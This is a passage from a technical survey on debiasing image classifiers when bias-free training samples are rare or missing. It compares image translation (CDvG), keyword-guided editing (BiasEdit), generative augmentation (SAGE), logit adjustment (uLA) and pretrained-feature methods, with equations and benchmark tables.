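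The effective sample size can be computed in one line of code, and a value of a few hundred in a set of 10,000 is a warning that a small number of images dominate training. But a high value doesn't show that the detector has found bias-free images. At complete correlation, when there are none to find, the example detector flags 500 bias-aligned images by mistake. Balancing them against the rest gives an effective sample size of 1,900, the same as for a data set where 5% of the images actually are bias-free.

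When a network memorises the flagged training images, it soon classifies them perfectly, but its accuracy on flagged held-out images stays low or falls as training continues. This gap is at best suggestive of memorisation, because images flagged by mistake are also difficult, and if 0.5% of images are bias-free, a held-out set of 2,000 contains only about ten of them.

A sharp fall in ordinary validation accuracy after reweighting points to false alarms. In the Waterbirds experiment by Seo and colleagues, accuracy on bias-aligned pictures dropped from 95.1% to 48.4%, and a validation set without bias-free images should show much the same drop. But the worst failures can occur without any such drop. On Colored MNIST, all eight methods correctly classified at least 99.9% of bias-aligned digits but at most 3% of bias-free ones.

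## Creating the missing samples by translating or editing images

When a training set has few or no bias-free images, practitioners can try to make some by altering existing images. If every 0 is red, a program can recolour some of them green and keep the label 0, so that a classifier trained on both versions can no longer rely on colour alone. But the method must first identify colour as the feature to change, which it can't do from completely correlated data alone. To identify the bias, CDvG (2023) assumes that the bias attribute is easier to learn than the core feature, while BiasEdit (2026) relies on pretrained models and the class names.

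### Translating the bias attribute with a biased network

Jung and colleagues built CDvG (contrastive debiasing via generative bias-transformation) around an image-translation network, which redraws an image of one class to look like another. These networks tend to change whatever is easiest to change. For example, an earlier one trained to turn apples into oranges sometimes produced apples with the colour and texture of an orange.

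The translator in CDvG is StarGAN, which has three parts. A generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and a target class $y'$ and produces a new image. A discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. A domain classifier $D_{\mathrm{cls}}$ learns to name the class of real training images, and the generator learns to produce images that the domain classifier assigns to the target class. The losses for these two tasks are

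$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{real}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log D_{\mathrm{cls}}(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fake}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log D_{\mathrm{cls}}(y' \mid G(x,y'))\big].$$

A reconstruction loss also requires that translating the new image back to its old class recovers the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The domain classifier is trained on biased data without any debiasing, so it learns the bias attribute. The generator can then get an image classified as the target class by changing only that attribute. If zeros are usually red and ones green, translating a red 0 to class 1 produces a green 0, the kind of bias-free image the training set lacks.

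Jung and colleagues checked this with two further classifiers trained on unbiased data, one for the bias attribute and one for the core feature. On translated Colored MNIST digits, the colour classifier's loss for the target class quickly fell to zero while the digit classifier's loss rose, so the new images had the target's colour but not its shape. On BFFHQ, the gap between the two losses was much smaller. Changes to the faces included pink lips and eye makeup when translating in one direction, and thick eyebrows and beards in the other.

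Once the translator is ready, CDvG trains the final classifier. It draws a random target class for each of the $N$ images in a batch and translates the image to that class. It then crops and flips the original and the translated copy at random. The classifier has to predict the original label for both. A contrastive loss also pulls the two versions together. If $z_i$ is a short vector that the network computes for image $i$, and $\mathrm{sim}_{i,j}$ is the cosine similarity of $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss for a pair is

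$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}_{i,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}_{i,k}/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ images in the batch, counting originals and copies. The loss is small only if an image is closer to its own translated copy than to anything else. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, so the comparison is strict. An unrelated image whose similarity is just 0.05 lower than the copy's has a term less than 1% as large. A red 0 and its green copy share their shape and handwriting but not their colour, so the network can bring them together only by ignoring colour.

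This procedure needs no bias-free images and does not use the translator at test time. The translator is small by current standards, about the size of the ResNet-18 networks that other debiasing methods use as biased models.

### How well translation works

Jung and colleagues also combined CDvG with the sample weights from Learning from Failure (LfF), applying each weight to both the original image and its translated copy. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets.

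| Bias-free ratio | Colored MNIST, CDvG | Colored MNIST, CDvG with LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10, CDvG | Corrupted CIFAR-10, CDvG with LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 48.5% | 42.8% | 52.3% |
| 2% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 38.0% | 35.2% | 47.5% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 96.5% | 30.7% | 33.3% | 43.8% |
| 0.5% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 25.6% | 31.5% | 39.1% |
| 0% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 15.9% | 28.4% | 29.2% |

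On Colored MNIST, CDvG's accuracy hardly depends on the proportion of bias-free training samples. With no bias-free digits, it scores 96.2%, compared with 12.5% for plain training. This is close to the 96.4% that Nam and colleagues measured for a network trained without the correlation between color and digit.

CDvG is less effective on Corrupted CIFAR-10 than on coloured digits. At a ratio of 0%, it reaches 28.4%, well above the 16.1% of plain training but far below the 80.0% that Nam and colleagues reached without the correlation. The type of bias may explain much of the difference between the datasets. Recolouring a digit leaves its shape intact, whereas turning a pixelated photograph into a foggy one requires restoring detail that the pixelation destroyed. At 2% and 5%, CDvG does worse than LfF, and at 5% it barely improves on plain training.

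The combined method does best at every ratio. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it gains ten points as the ratio of bias-free samples rises from 0% to 0.5%, while CDvG alone gains only three. A few real bias-free images therefore still provide something that the translated ones don't, and are worth using when available.

On BFFHQ, when the training set had no bias-free faces, CDvG scored 48.8% on bias-free faces, compared with 37.9% for plain training. This is still slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. When 0.5% of the training faces were bias-free, CDvG scored 56.8%, LfF scored 58.1%, and the two combined scored 62.2%.

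An appendix to the same paper reports different results for CDvG at 0%: 96.0% on Colored MNIST, 31.2% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 42.8% on BFFHQ. The paper doesn't explain the differences. The Colored MNIST result is stable, but the six-point difference on BFFHQ is more than half of CDvG's apparent gain over plain training on that dataset.

The paper also tests a newer translator, StarGAN v2, which is six times as large. It raised accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 from 42.8% to 47.8% at a ratio of 5%. The paper also lists a score of 32.3% at a ratio of 0%, but that row is probably mislabelled, because its scores for plain training and ordinary CDvG are those from the 0.5% experiment. Jung and colleagues had to replace part of StarGAN v2's discriminator with a domain classifier, which made the translator focus much more on the bias. Practitioners therefore can't assume that every modern translator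 will have the bias that CDvG needs.

An ablation on Corrupted CIFAR-10 separates the two parts of the method.

| Training | 0% bias-free | 5% bias-free |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16.0% | 41.1% |
| Contrastive loss, no translation | 18.3% | 31.1% |
| Translation, no contrastive loss | 24.3% | 42.6% |
| Both (CDvG) | 28.4% | 42.8% |

Without translation, adding the contrastive loss lowers the classifier's score by ten points at 5%. This makes sense because the loss pulls together two crops of the same photograph with the same damage, and the damage is one of the easiest things for the network to match. With translated copies, the loss adds about four points at 0% and almost nothing at 5%.

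The translator can also change several attributes at once. In Biased MNIST, the digit's colour, the background's colour and texture, and extra letters and their colours all correlate with the class. CDvG scored 49.5% on this dataset, compared with 36.8% for plain training.

### When the translator changes the wrong feature

CDvG depends on the bias attribute being easier to learn than the core feature. Jung and colleagues state this assumption but don't test what happens when it fails. In the colour-naming task from Nam and colleagues, where colour is the core feature, the domain classifier would still learn colour, so the translator would still recolour a red digit 0 as green. CDvG would then train the classifier to call the green image "red" and to give both images the same features. Plain training scores almost 100% on this task, so CDvG would probably make an already accurate classifier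 much worse.

Partial failures are more likely in practice. A translator that makes a face more masculine may also make it look older, and CDvG would still use the original label, "young". The small gap between the two losses on BFFHQ suggests that something like this happened, which could be one reason for the low score there.

A practitioner can check for both problems before training the classifier. If translated zeros look like ones, or translated young faces look old, the new images will do harm. The check requires someone who knows what the label is supposed to mean, which is information the translator lacks.

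### BiasEdit: finding the bias by counting keywords

BiasEdit, by Seo and colleagues, uses pretrained models to identify the bias attribute and then edit it. It first runs LLaVA, a vision-language model that describes images in words, on every training image to get a list of keywords, such as "male", "tie" and "glasses" for a photograph of a doctor. It then chooses a keyword $a$ for each class $c$ in two steps.

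The keyword has to be more common in that class than chance would predict. Let $Z_c$ be 1 if an image belongs to class $c$, and let $W_a$ be 1 if its list contains keyword $a$. The condition is

$$P(Z_c = 1 \mid W_a = 1) > P(Z_c = 1).$$

Among the keywords that meet this condition, BiasEdit picks the one with the highest mutual information,

$$\mathrm{MI}(Z_c; W_a) = H(Z_c) - H(Z_c \mid W_a),$$

which measures how much the keyword reduces uncertainty about the class. It leaves out the name of the class itself.

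Suppose a training set has 1,000 portraits, 500 of young women and 500 of old men. The counts below are invented and allow for a few mistakes by the vision-language model.

| Keyword | Young faces with it | Old faces with it | Share young | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 5 | 485 | 1% | 0.86 |
| woman | 480 | 10 | 98% | 0.81 |
| grey hair | 0 | 300 | 0% | 0.40 |
| dress | 150 | 0 | 100% | 0.17 |
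| snacks | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.001 |
| smile | 300 | 290 | 51% | 0.0003 |

With two equally common classes, the uncertainty about the class is 1 bit before any keyword is known. Of the 490 images with "woman", 98% are young, which leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty. Of the 510 without it, 96% are old, which leaves 0.24 bits. The average is about 0.19 bits, so the keyword provides about 0.81 bits of information about the class.

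For the class "young", the keywords "woman", "dress", "snacks" and "smile" pass the first test because more than half of the images with each keyword belong to that class. "Woman" has the highest mutual information of the four. For "old", the candidates are "man" and "grey hair", and "man" ranks higher.

Both steps are necessary. Without mutual information, a keyword that appears once can look perfectly predictive, and on BFFHQ, Seo and colleagues' method picked "snacks" for young and "brazil" for old. With mutual information alone, it picked "man" for both classes. The two classes always get the same keyword in this case, because a keyword has the same mutual information with being young as with being old. With both steps, the method picked "woman" for young and "man" for old.

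### Editing the bias or the class

BiasEdit then uses Step1X-Edit, a model that edits images according to written instructions, to make two new images from each original. A *bias edit* changes the bias attribute and keeps the label, so a young woman becomes a young man, still labelled "young". A *class edit* changes the core feature and the label but keeps the bias attribute, so the same young woman becomes an old woman, labelled "old". Both new images are bias-free. BiasEdit adds them to the original images and runs plain training on the combined set.

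With no bias-free images in the original training data, BiasEdit gave these accuracies.

| Dataset | Plain, bias-free images | Plain, bias-aligned images | BiasEdit, bias-free images | BiasEdit, bias-aligned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.6% | 100.0% | 91.3% | 96.6% |
| BFFHQ | 38.0% | 99.3% | 62.5% | 98.9% |
| Dogs and Cats | 20.0% | 97.3% | 59.0% | 96.9% |
| Waterbirds | 21.7% | 95.1% | 58.3% | 91.5% |

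Reweighting methods raised accuracy on bias-free images but greatly reduced it on bias-aligned ones. BiasEdit loses less than four points on bias-aligned images and gains between 24 and 91 points on bias-free ones, so the network must have learned more about the core feature. On the three photographic datasets, however, it still classifies only about 60% of bias-free images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

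This gap is surprising. If every edit works, two thirds of the new training images are bias-free, so the original association between gender and age is wrong twice as often as it is right. A network that applied one gender rule to every image should do worse on bias-aligned faces, but BiasEdit's classifier does 36 points better on them. This may be because the network can tell edited photographs from real ones. Gender and age are still perfectly correlated in the unedited images, so the network could keep using gender for those, and all the test images are unedited. Seo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and failed edits could also contribute. A practitioner could investigate by running the unedited images through the editor too, with an instruction that changes nothing important, so that every training image has the same traces of editing.

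On BFFHQ, BiasEdit scores 62.5% on bias-free faces and CDvG scores 48.8%, though the plain baselines are almost identical. On Colored MNIST, CDvG does better, scoring 96.2% on the balanced test set, compared with about 92% for BiasEdit. CDvG's translator can learn the exact shades from the images, while BiasEdit has to describe them with words such as "red" and "orange".

### Which edits help, and why not generate new images

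Seo and colleagues trained the same classifier on different combinations of images, again starting from data with no bias-free samples. The scores below are the average of the accuracies on bias-free and bias-aligned images. A classifier that follows only the bias would get 50% by this measure, even on Colored MNIST.

| Training set | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs and Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
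| Original images only | 50.3% | 68.6% | 58.7% | 58.4% |
| With images generated from text | 69.1% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| With bias edits | 94.4% | 78.9% | 73.4% | 66.9% |
| With class edits | 63.1% | 75.5% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| With both kinds of edit | 94.0% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 74.9% |
| With both, reduced to the original size | 92.7% | 80.3% | 73.1% | 74.1% |

Bias edits work better than class edits on three of the datasets, while class edits work better on Waterbirds. The difference is largest on Colored MNIST, presumably because an editor can recolour a digit more reliably than it can redraw a 3 as a 7. Using both is best on all the photographic datasets. The last row shows that most of the gain doesn't come from tripling the data, although the score on Dogs and Cats drops five points when the set shrinks.

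To generate new images, Seo and colleagues captioned each training image, changed the bias attribute or the class in the caption, and gave the new caption to a text-to-image model. The generated images helped much less than edited ones on every dataset, and on BFFHQ they lowered accuracy by more than six points. A caption leaves out pose, camera angle and much else, so the generated images differ from the originals in many ways. An edited image keeps most of those details and changes mainly the attribute in question.

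Seo and colleagues also tested two biases together on CelebA. They arranged the training images so that most smiling people were young women and most of the others were older men. BiasEdit's top two keywords were "female" and "young" for smiling, and "male" and "middle-aged" for not smiling. BiasEdit's worst-group accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 46.9% for plain training and 53.8% for the best other method. Accuracy on test images with the same correlations as the training set hardly changed (96.5% against 96.6%).

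The gain was much smaller on a less tidy dataset of web photographs of doctors and nurses from LAION. BiasEdit correctly detected that most of the doctors were male and most of the nurses female. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to 53.1% on bias-free images but fell from 92.4% to 88.3% on bias-aligned ones, so the average improved by only 2.5 points. Yet when 22 participants rated 80 randomly chosen edits on a five-point scale, the average scores were 4.1 for making the intended change, 4.3 for preserving other attributes and 4.3 for looking natural. Edits that convince human viewers therefore do not guarantee a large gain in accuracy.

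BiasEdit also needs up to 50 GB of graphics memory to describe and edit images, though training the classifier afterwards needs less.

### Why keywords from misclassified images stop working

An earlier method, Bias-to-Text (B2T), also describes the bias in words but looks for it in a classifier's mistakes. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, take the validation images of one class that a plainly trained network gets wrong, caption them automatically and extract common keywords. To check a keyword $a$, they use CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image:

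$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{correct}}),$$

where the two terms are the keyword's average similarity to the misclassified and the correctly classified images of that class. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scores 3.61 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scores −0.09 because it fits both sets of images equally well. As Kim and colleagues note, the keywords describe the opposite of the bias. A network that associates waterbirds with water fails on those in forests, so the method finds "forest".

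Guessing bias labels from the keywords works very well when enough bias-free images are available. Kim and colleagues guessed a label for each image this way and then ran group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, slightly higher than with the true bias labels. But about half of the images in the Waterbirds validation set are bias-free.

Seo and colleagues ran B2T on BFFHQ at three bias-free ratios. At 5%, the top keywords were "man" for young faces and "woman" for old ones, which correctly identify gender as the bias. At 1%, the top keyword for young faces was still "man", but for old faces it was "hat". At 0%, the top keywords were "glasses" and "jugglings". BiasEdit's rule returned "woman" and "man" at all three ratios.

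B2T can find "man" only if the network misclassifies some young men, and without bias-free images there are none to misclassify. The few young faces that the network still gets wrong are hard for unrelated reasons, so their captions have nothing to do with gender. Even if 1% of the images were bias-free, a random sample of 3,600 faces would include only about 18 young men and 18 old women. BiasEdit's rule instead detects the correlation itself, which is strongest when there are no exceptions.

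But B2T's reliance on mistakes helps it separate bias from the core feature. A keyword that describes the core feature fits correctly and incorrectly classified images about equally, so its score stays near zero. BiasEdit's rule uses mutual information, which can't distinguish the bias attribute from the core feature because both predict the class.

### What BiasEdit can mistake for a bias

Grey hair helps make a face look old, but in the example it has the second-highest mutual information for the class "old". If the vision-language model had mentioned gender less often, "grey hair" could have come first. The editor would then have given old men dark hair and kept the label "old". Leaving out the class name removes "old" from the list but can leave visible signs of old age on it.

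This came close to happening in results from Seo and colleagues. On Colored MNIST, the third-ranked keyword for the digit 1 was "thin" at every bias-free ratio, and for the digit 0 it was "circle" at ratios of 1% and 5%. These keywords describe the shapes of the digits, but they did no harm because BiasEdit uses only the top keyword on this dataset. In the CelebA test with two biases, however, it used the top two, and someone who doesn't know how many biases there are would have to decide how many keywords to use.

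The right edits depend on the class names. If the same portraits were labeled "woman" and "man", the rule would exclude those words and might choose "young" as the bias. The editor would then make women older without changing their labels, which would be correct because gender would now be the core feature. Names such as "defect type 7" would give the editor very little information.

The model also has to be able to describe the bias in words. Kim and colleagues warn that captioning models trained on web images may produce captions of little use for medical or satellite images. In tissue slides, the bias can be a difference in staining or scanner between hospitals, which a general model is unlikely to describe. None of the four main benchmarks for BiasEdit has this kind of bias.

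### Asking a person about the edits

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained classifier and edits each image until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher, who is a person who knows the task, then compares the original with the edited image and decides whether the core feature has changed. For example, if a hair colour classifier stops predicting "blond" because the edit turned a blond woman into a blond man, the teacher says that the hair hasn't changed. The method then adds the edited image to the training set with the label "blond" and retrains the classifier.

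This addresses the main risk in CDvG, that a translated image gets a wrong label without anyone noticing. The teacher needs to know what blond hair looks like but doesn't need to suspect in advance that the classifier relies on gender. Looking at thousands of image pairs is a lot of work, so for large experiments the paper uses artificial teachers with privileged information, such as a classifier trained on data without the correlation, but a practitioner who had such a classifier wouldn't need to debias another one.

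Edits can also change several things at once, such as hair colour and gender, which makes the teacher's decision harder. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) try to separate these changes in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. Their method, DiDAE, uses a pretrained model to turn an image into a list of numbers, shifts those numbers along one learned direction at a time, and converts the result back into an image. The teacher looks at a few image pairs that show what a direction changes, then makes one decision for that direction instead of one per image.

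They tested this on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways. The edited images showed that one direction, automatically named "bin", changed the body of the car and was therefore part of the core feature, although the name sounds irrelevant. Another, called "tracks", represented a central view down a receding track, not the presence of rails. Correcting the classifier along that direction raised its average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The gain is small because the classifier was already good, but the example shows that keywords can mislead anyone who doesn't also look at the images.

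### Generating more of what is already rare

Other methods generate images without naming the bias, but they require some bias-free samples. *DiffInject* (2024) selects training images with a high loss, treats them as bias-free, and uses a diffusion model to create new images from them. The new images inherit the labels of the selected ones. If the training set contained no bias-free images, every image it selected would be wrongly treated as bias-free.

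*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) looks for small clusters instead. It clusters the images of each class by their CLIP features, assigns each cluster an artificial word, and fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion on prompts that combine the class name with that word. It then merges clusters whose words have become nearly equivalent into groups and generates as many new images as the training set contains. A group with $n$ training images is chosen with probability proportional to $1/n$, so smaller groups are chosen more often.

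In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water tend to form separate clusters. Luo and colleagues show one cluster of each kind with only 25 training images. They estimate that adding the generated images raised the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5%, and of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 21.6%. Training on this larger set raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%. Adding the same number of images from ordinary Stable Diffusion, prompted only with the class name, lowered it from 73.2% to 70.5%. Seo and colleagues also got poor results from text-generated images.

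Most of SAGE's gain comes from a final step that retrains only the last layer on a small generated set with equal numbers from each group of clusters. With this step, worst-group accuracy reached 89.5% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the full method scored 85.7%, against 44.6% for plain training. SAGE uses no bias labels in training or validation, so these results are stronger than they look next to those of methods tuned on labelled groups. The amount of generated data also matters, since adding only a quarter as many images as the training set contained reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 65.9%, well below the result with no generated images.

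SAGE can't do the same when there are no bias-free images. If all the waterbirds are on water, the small clusters might contain birds on muddy ponds or in rough seas, and the generator would produce more of those rather than waterbirds in forests. Even at a ratio of 0.5%, the running example has only five bias-free images per class, which may be too few to form clusters.

SAGE raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 79.1% on a MetaShift benchmark with no bias-free training images. The training set shows cats only on sofas and beds, and dogs only on benches and bikes. All the test animals are on shelves, a background that appears with neither class in training. A shelf gives little help to a classifier that relies on backgrounds, but it doesn't consistently favor the wrong class as a bench behind a cat would. The result shows that more varied training images can help with an unfamiliar background,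 but Luo and colleagues didn't test cats on benches or dogs on sofas.

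## Starting from features learned without class labels

A practitioner can start from a network that already represents the core feature instead of creating the missing images. Self-supervised pretraining produces such a network from images without class labels, using a task constructed from the images themselves. In the common contrastive version, the network learns to match two randomly altered copies of each image among copies of many other images.

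When hundreds of images are red, the network can't match two copies of an image by colour alone, so it also has to represent shape and handwriting. Plain training doesn't require this, because the loss is already close to zero once colour predicts the label.

Pretraining does not remove the bias attribute from the features, though. Tsirigotis and colleagues pretrained a network on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at a bias-free ratio of 1% and fitted linear classifiers to its features. A classifier trained to predict the corruption type scored 82.1% on balanced test images. Another, trained to predict the object, scored 98.9% on images where object and corruption were correlated as in training but only 36.5% on balanced ones, so it relied heavily on the corruption.

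### Unsupervised logit adjustment

Tsirigotis and colleagues put this biased classifier to use in a method called unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA). The class it predicts for an image stands in for the missing bias label, so a red 3 that it classifies as 0 counts as "red". uLA then estimates from the training set how often each true class occurs with each predicted class. A second network, which starts from the same pretrained features, trains with the probabilities

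$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat{p}(y \mid \hat{b}(x))\big),$$

where $h(x)_y$ is the second network's raw score (logit) for class $y$, $\hat{b}(x)$ is the biased model's prediction, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The added term already contains what colour reveals about the label, so the network has to learn only the rest. At test time uLA drops the term and uses $h$ alone.

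In the running example at a ratio of 1%, the classes are digits. About 99% of red images are zeros, and each other digit accounts for about 0.11%. If the biased model predicts from colour alone and $\eta = 1$, the adjustment for a red image is $\log 0.99 = -0.01$ for class 0 and $\log 0.0011 = -6.8$ for class 3. The table shows the effect on a red 3 when the network's own score is zero for every class except 3.

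| Network's own score for 3 | Probability of 3 in training | Probability of 3 at test time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6.8 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 96% | 99.96% |

To reach even 50% in training, the network needs enough evidence from the shape to be 99% certain at test time. A red 0, by contrast, already has a probability of 99% when all the network's own scores are zero, so the network gains almost nothing by learning that red means 0.

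When color and class are completely correlated, every red image is a zero. For a red image, the conditional probability is 1 for class 0, which adds $\log 1 = 0$ to that class's logit, and 0 for the other classes, which adds $\log 0 = -\infty$ to theirs. The adjusted probability of class 0 is then 1 whatever the network computes, so the loss and its gradient are zero. Since uLA starts the second network with a random last layer, that network would still perform at chance at test time. In practice, uLA averages the biased model's probabilities instead of counting its predictions, so the estimates fall slightly short of 0 and 1. The small remaining loss comes from images on which the biased model is uncertain, not from real exceptions to the correlation.

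A conditional probability of 0 is useful when only some combinations are missing. If blue cubes never occur in training, the adjustment removes "cube" from the options for every blue object. Training then doesn't teach the network that blue objects are not cubes, as plain training would. This works only if the biased model's predictions follow colour.

### Results when bias-free images are scarce

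The table gives group-balanced accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10. LC is an earlier logit-adjustment method that trains its biased model alongside the classifier.

| Method | Use of bias labels | 0.5% bias-free | 1% bias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | none | 23.1% | 25.8% |
| LfF | validation | 28.6% | 33.1% |
| DFA | validation | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| LC | validation | 34.6% | 37.3% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 33.4% | 38.3% |
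| uLA | none | 34.4% | 62.5% |

When 1% of the training images are bias-free, uLA beats group DRO by 24 points without bias labels. It also leads at 2% and 5%, but at 0.5% it ties with the best of the others. The other methods lose three to seven points when the ratio falls from 1% to 0.5%, while uLA loses 28, so having fewer bias-free images probably doesn't explain the whole drop. uLA may also have chosen poor settings, because the score it uses to choose them depends partly on the biased model's predictions.

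uLA did about as well on Colored MNIST as methods tuned with bias labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for plain training. LC scored higher on both (90.5% and 88.1%), though it used bias labels for validation. For Waterbirds, uLA started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so its features came from a much larger set of photographs outside Waterbirds.

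Tsirigotis and colleagues also tested pretraining followed by plain training, without the adjustment. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 and CelebA, this did little better than training from scratch, so the adjustment was essential. Using true bias labels for the adjustment improved the results only slightly, so the biased model's predictions were good substitutes. Accuracy also depended on the self-supervised method used for pretraining. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1%, it was 62.5% with MoCo v2+, 59.7% with BYOL and 50.1% with Barlow Twins.

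### Shapes in colours that training never showed

On sMPI3D, the robot-arm test, uLA did far better than the usual methods when the training data included each shape in only two of the six colours. The table also includes results for the easier versions. Its last column gives the lowest accuracy uLA could have had on unseen combinations given its overall score, calculated by assuming it classified every seen combination correctly.

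| Colours per shape | Combinations seen | Plain training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | uLA | uLA on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 59.6% | at least 39% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 80.5% | at least 61% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 91.1% | at least 73% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 98.1% | at least 88% |

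Guessing among six shapes would score 17%, so uLA generalised substantially to combinations it had never seen. But the test is easier than complete correlation, where each shape would have only one colour. Tsirigotis and colleagues did not test that version. With two colours per shape, each colour also occurs with two shapes, so a classifier that used only colour could not fit the training labels and would get half of the training images wrong.

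The gain here comes from pretraining rather than the adjustment. The adjustment worked much better with true bias labels than with the biased model's predictions, so those predictions were poor substitutes for colour labels. With three colours per shape, a linear classifier on the pretrained features named the correct shape in 98.2% of images showing the training combinations. Colour alone would have given the right answer only a third of the time, so the classifier must have been using shape, which may explain why the predictions tracked colour poorly. The classifier already scored 66.1% on the balanced test set, well above the 47.7% from plain training.

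The pretraining task may have supplied some outside information. On sMPI3D, the random alterations included changing the colours and turning images grey, which trains a network to treat differently coloured copies as the same object. Tsirigotis and colleagues checked that the features still contained colour, and a linear classifier could identify the colour in 87.2% of balanced test images. The alterations could still have made colour less prominent relative to shape. This concern does not apply to Colored MNIST, where the pretraining used only crops and blur.

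### Why good features can still give a biased classifier

Suppose a pretrained network represented every property of an image separately, with one number for colour and another for shape. A classifier trained on these numbers could still rely on colour if nearly all its labelled images were bias-aligned. Park, Jung and colleagues describe this problem in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization* and conclude that bias-free samples remain important even when the features are good.

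To find those samples, they pretrain a second network that is deliberately poor. They had noticed that a network's features become more redundant as the correlation in its training data gets stronger. Their method adds a loss that rewards redundancy,

$$\ell_{\mathrm{reg}} = -\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between features $i$ and $j$ across a batch. This loss needs no labels, and it leaves the network room for little besides the bias attribute. A linear classifier on these features then acts as the biased model, and its errors receive extra weight when the main classifier trains.

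Park and colleagues tested the loss on networks trained with class labels at a bias-free ratio of 5%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, an ordinary network misclassified only 0.06% of the bias-free images, because it had memorised nearly all of them. With the redundancy loss, the network misclassified 51.4% of them, and 71.4% of all its errors were bias-free images. On Waterbirds, the loss improved modestly on Just Train Twice, raising recall from 48.8% to 55.0% and precision from 49.0% to 54.8%.

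A simpler change is to *whiten* the features, which means rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights relies more on directions in which the features vary a lot, because a small weight is enough to separate the classes along them. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) found that whitening the features of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without bias labels. Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the bias attribute is the presence of negation words, perhaps because that attribute does not dominate the features in the same way.

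Holstege and colleagues also analyse a simplified dataset with one core feature, one bias attribute and many noise features. The first two are equally noisy, with variance $\sigma^2$ relative to their scale. If $r$ is the bias-free ratio and $\rho = 1-2r$, their theorem implies that after whitening

$$\frac{\text{influence of the core feature}}{\text{influence of the bias attribute}} = \frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{\rho\,\sigma^2}.$$

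With $\sigma = 0.1$, the core feature has 22 times the influence of the bias attribute when the ratio of bias-free samples is 5%, about five times at 1% and three times at 0.5%. This advantage disappears as the ratio approaches zero. Whitening removes the preference for the bias attribute, but the classifier needs bias-free samples to prefer the core feature.

### Large pretrained models

Networks can still be biased after pretraining on hundreds of millions of images, even though those images contain far more combinations of attributes than any benchmark's training set. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) concluded in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps a model handle unfamiliar kinds of data but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

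Later results with frozen features fit this rule. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) fitted classifiers to features from four pretrained networks, including CLIP and the self-supervised DINOv2. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy after plain training ranged from 20% to 84%, depending on the network and dataset. Methods designed to protect the worst group, some of which used bias labels, averaged 63% to 95% on the same features. The pretrained networks had therefore often captured the core feature even when plain training failed to use it.

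*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) tests CLIP features at complete correlation by removing the bias-free samples from the training sets. Its linear classifier starts from CLIP's representation of the class names. Without any training, this classifier performs *zero-shot* classification, assigning each image to the class whose name matches it best. The paper's method uses a language model to help identify words such as "bamboo" that have become associated with one class, then penalises any difference in how strongly the classes respond to each word. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

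| Classifier on CLIP features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 35.2% | 72.8% |
| Plain training | 43.2% | 9.6% |
| Group DRO | 38.9% | 8.1% |
| Penalty on random unrelated words | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| Penalty on identified words | 57.9% | 10.4% |

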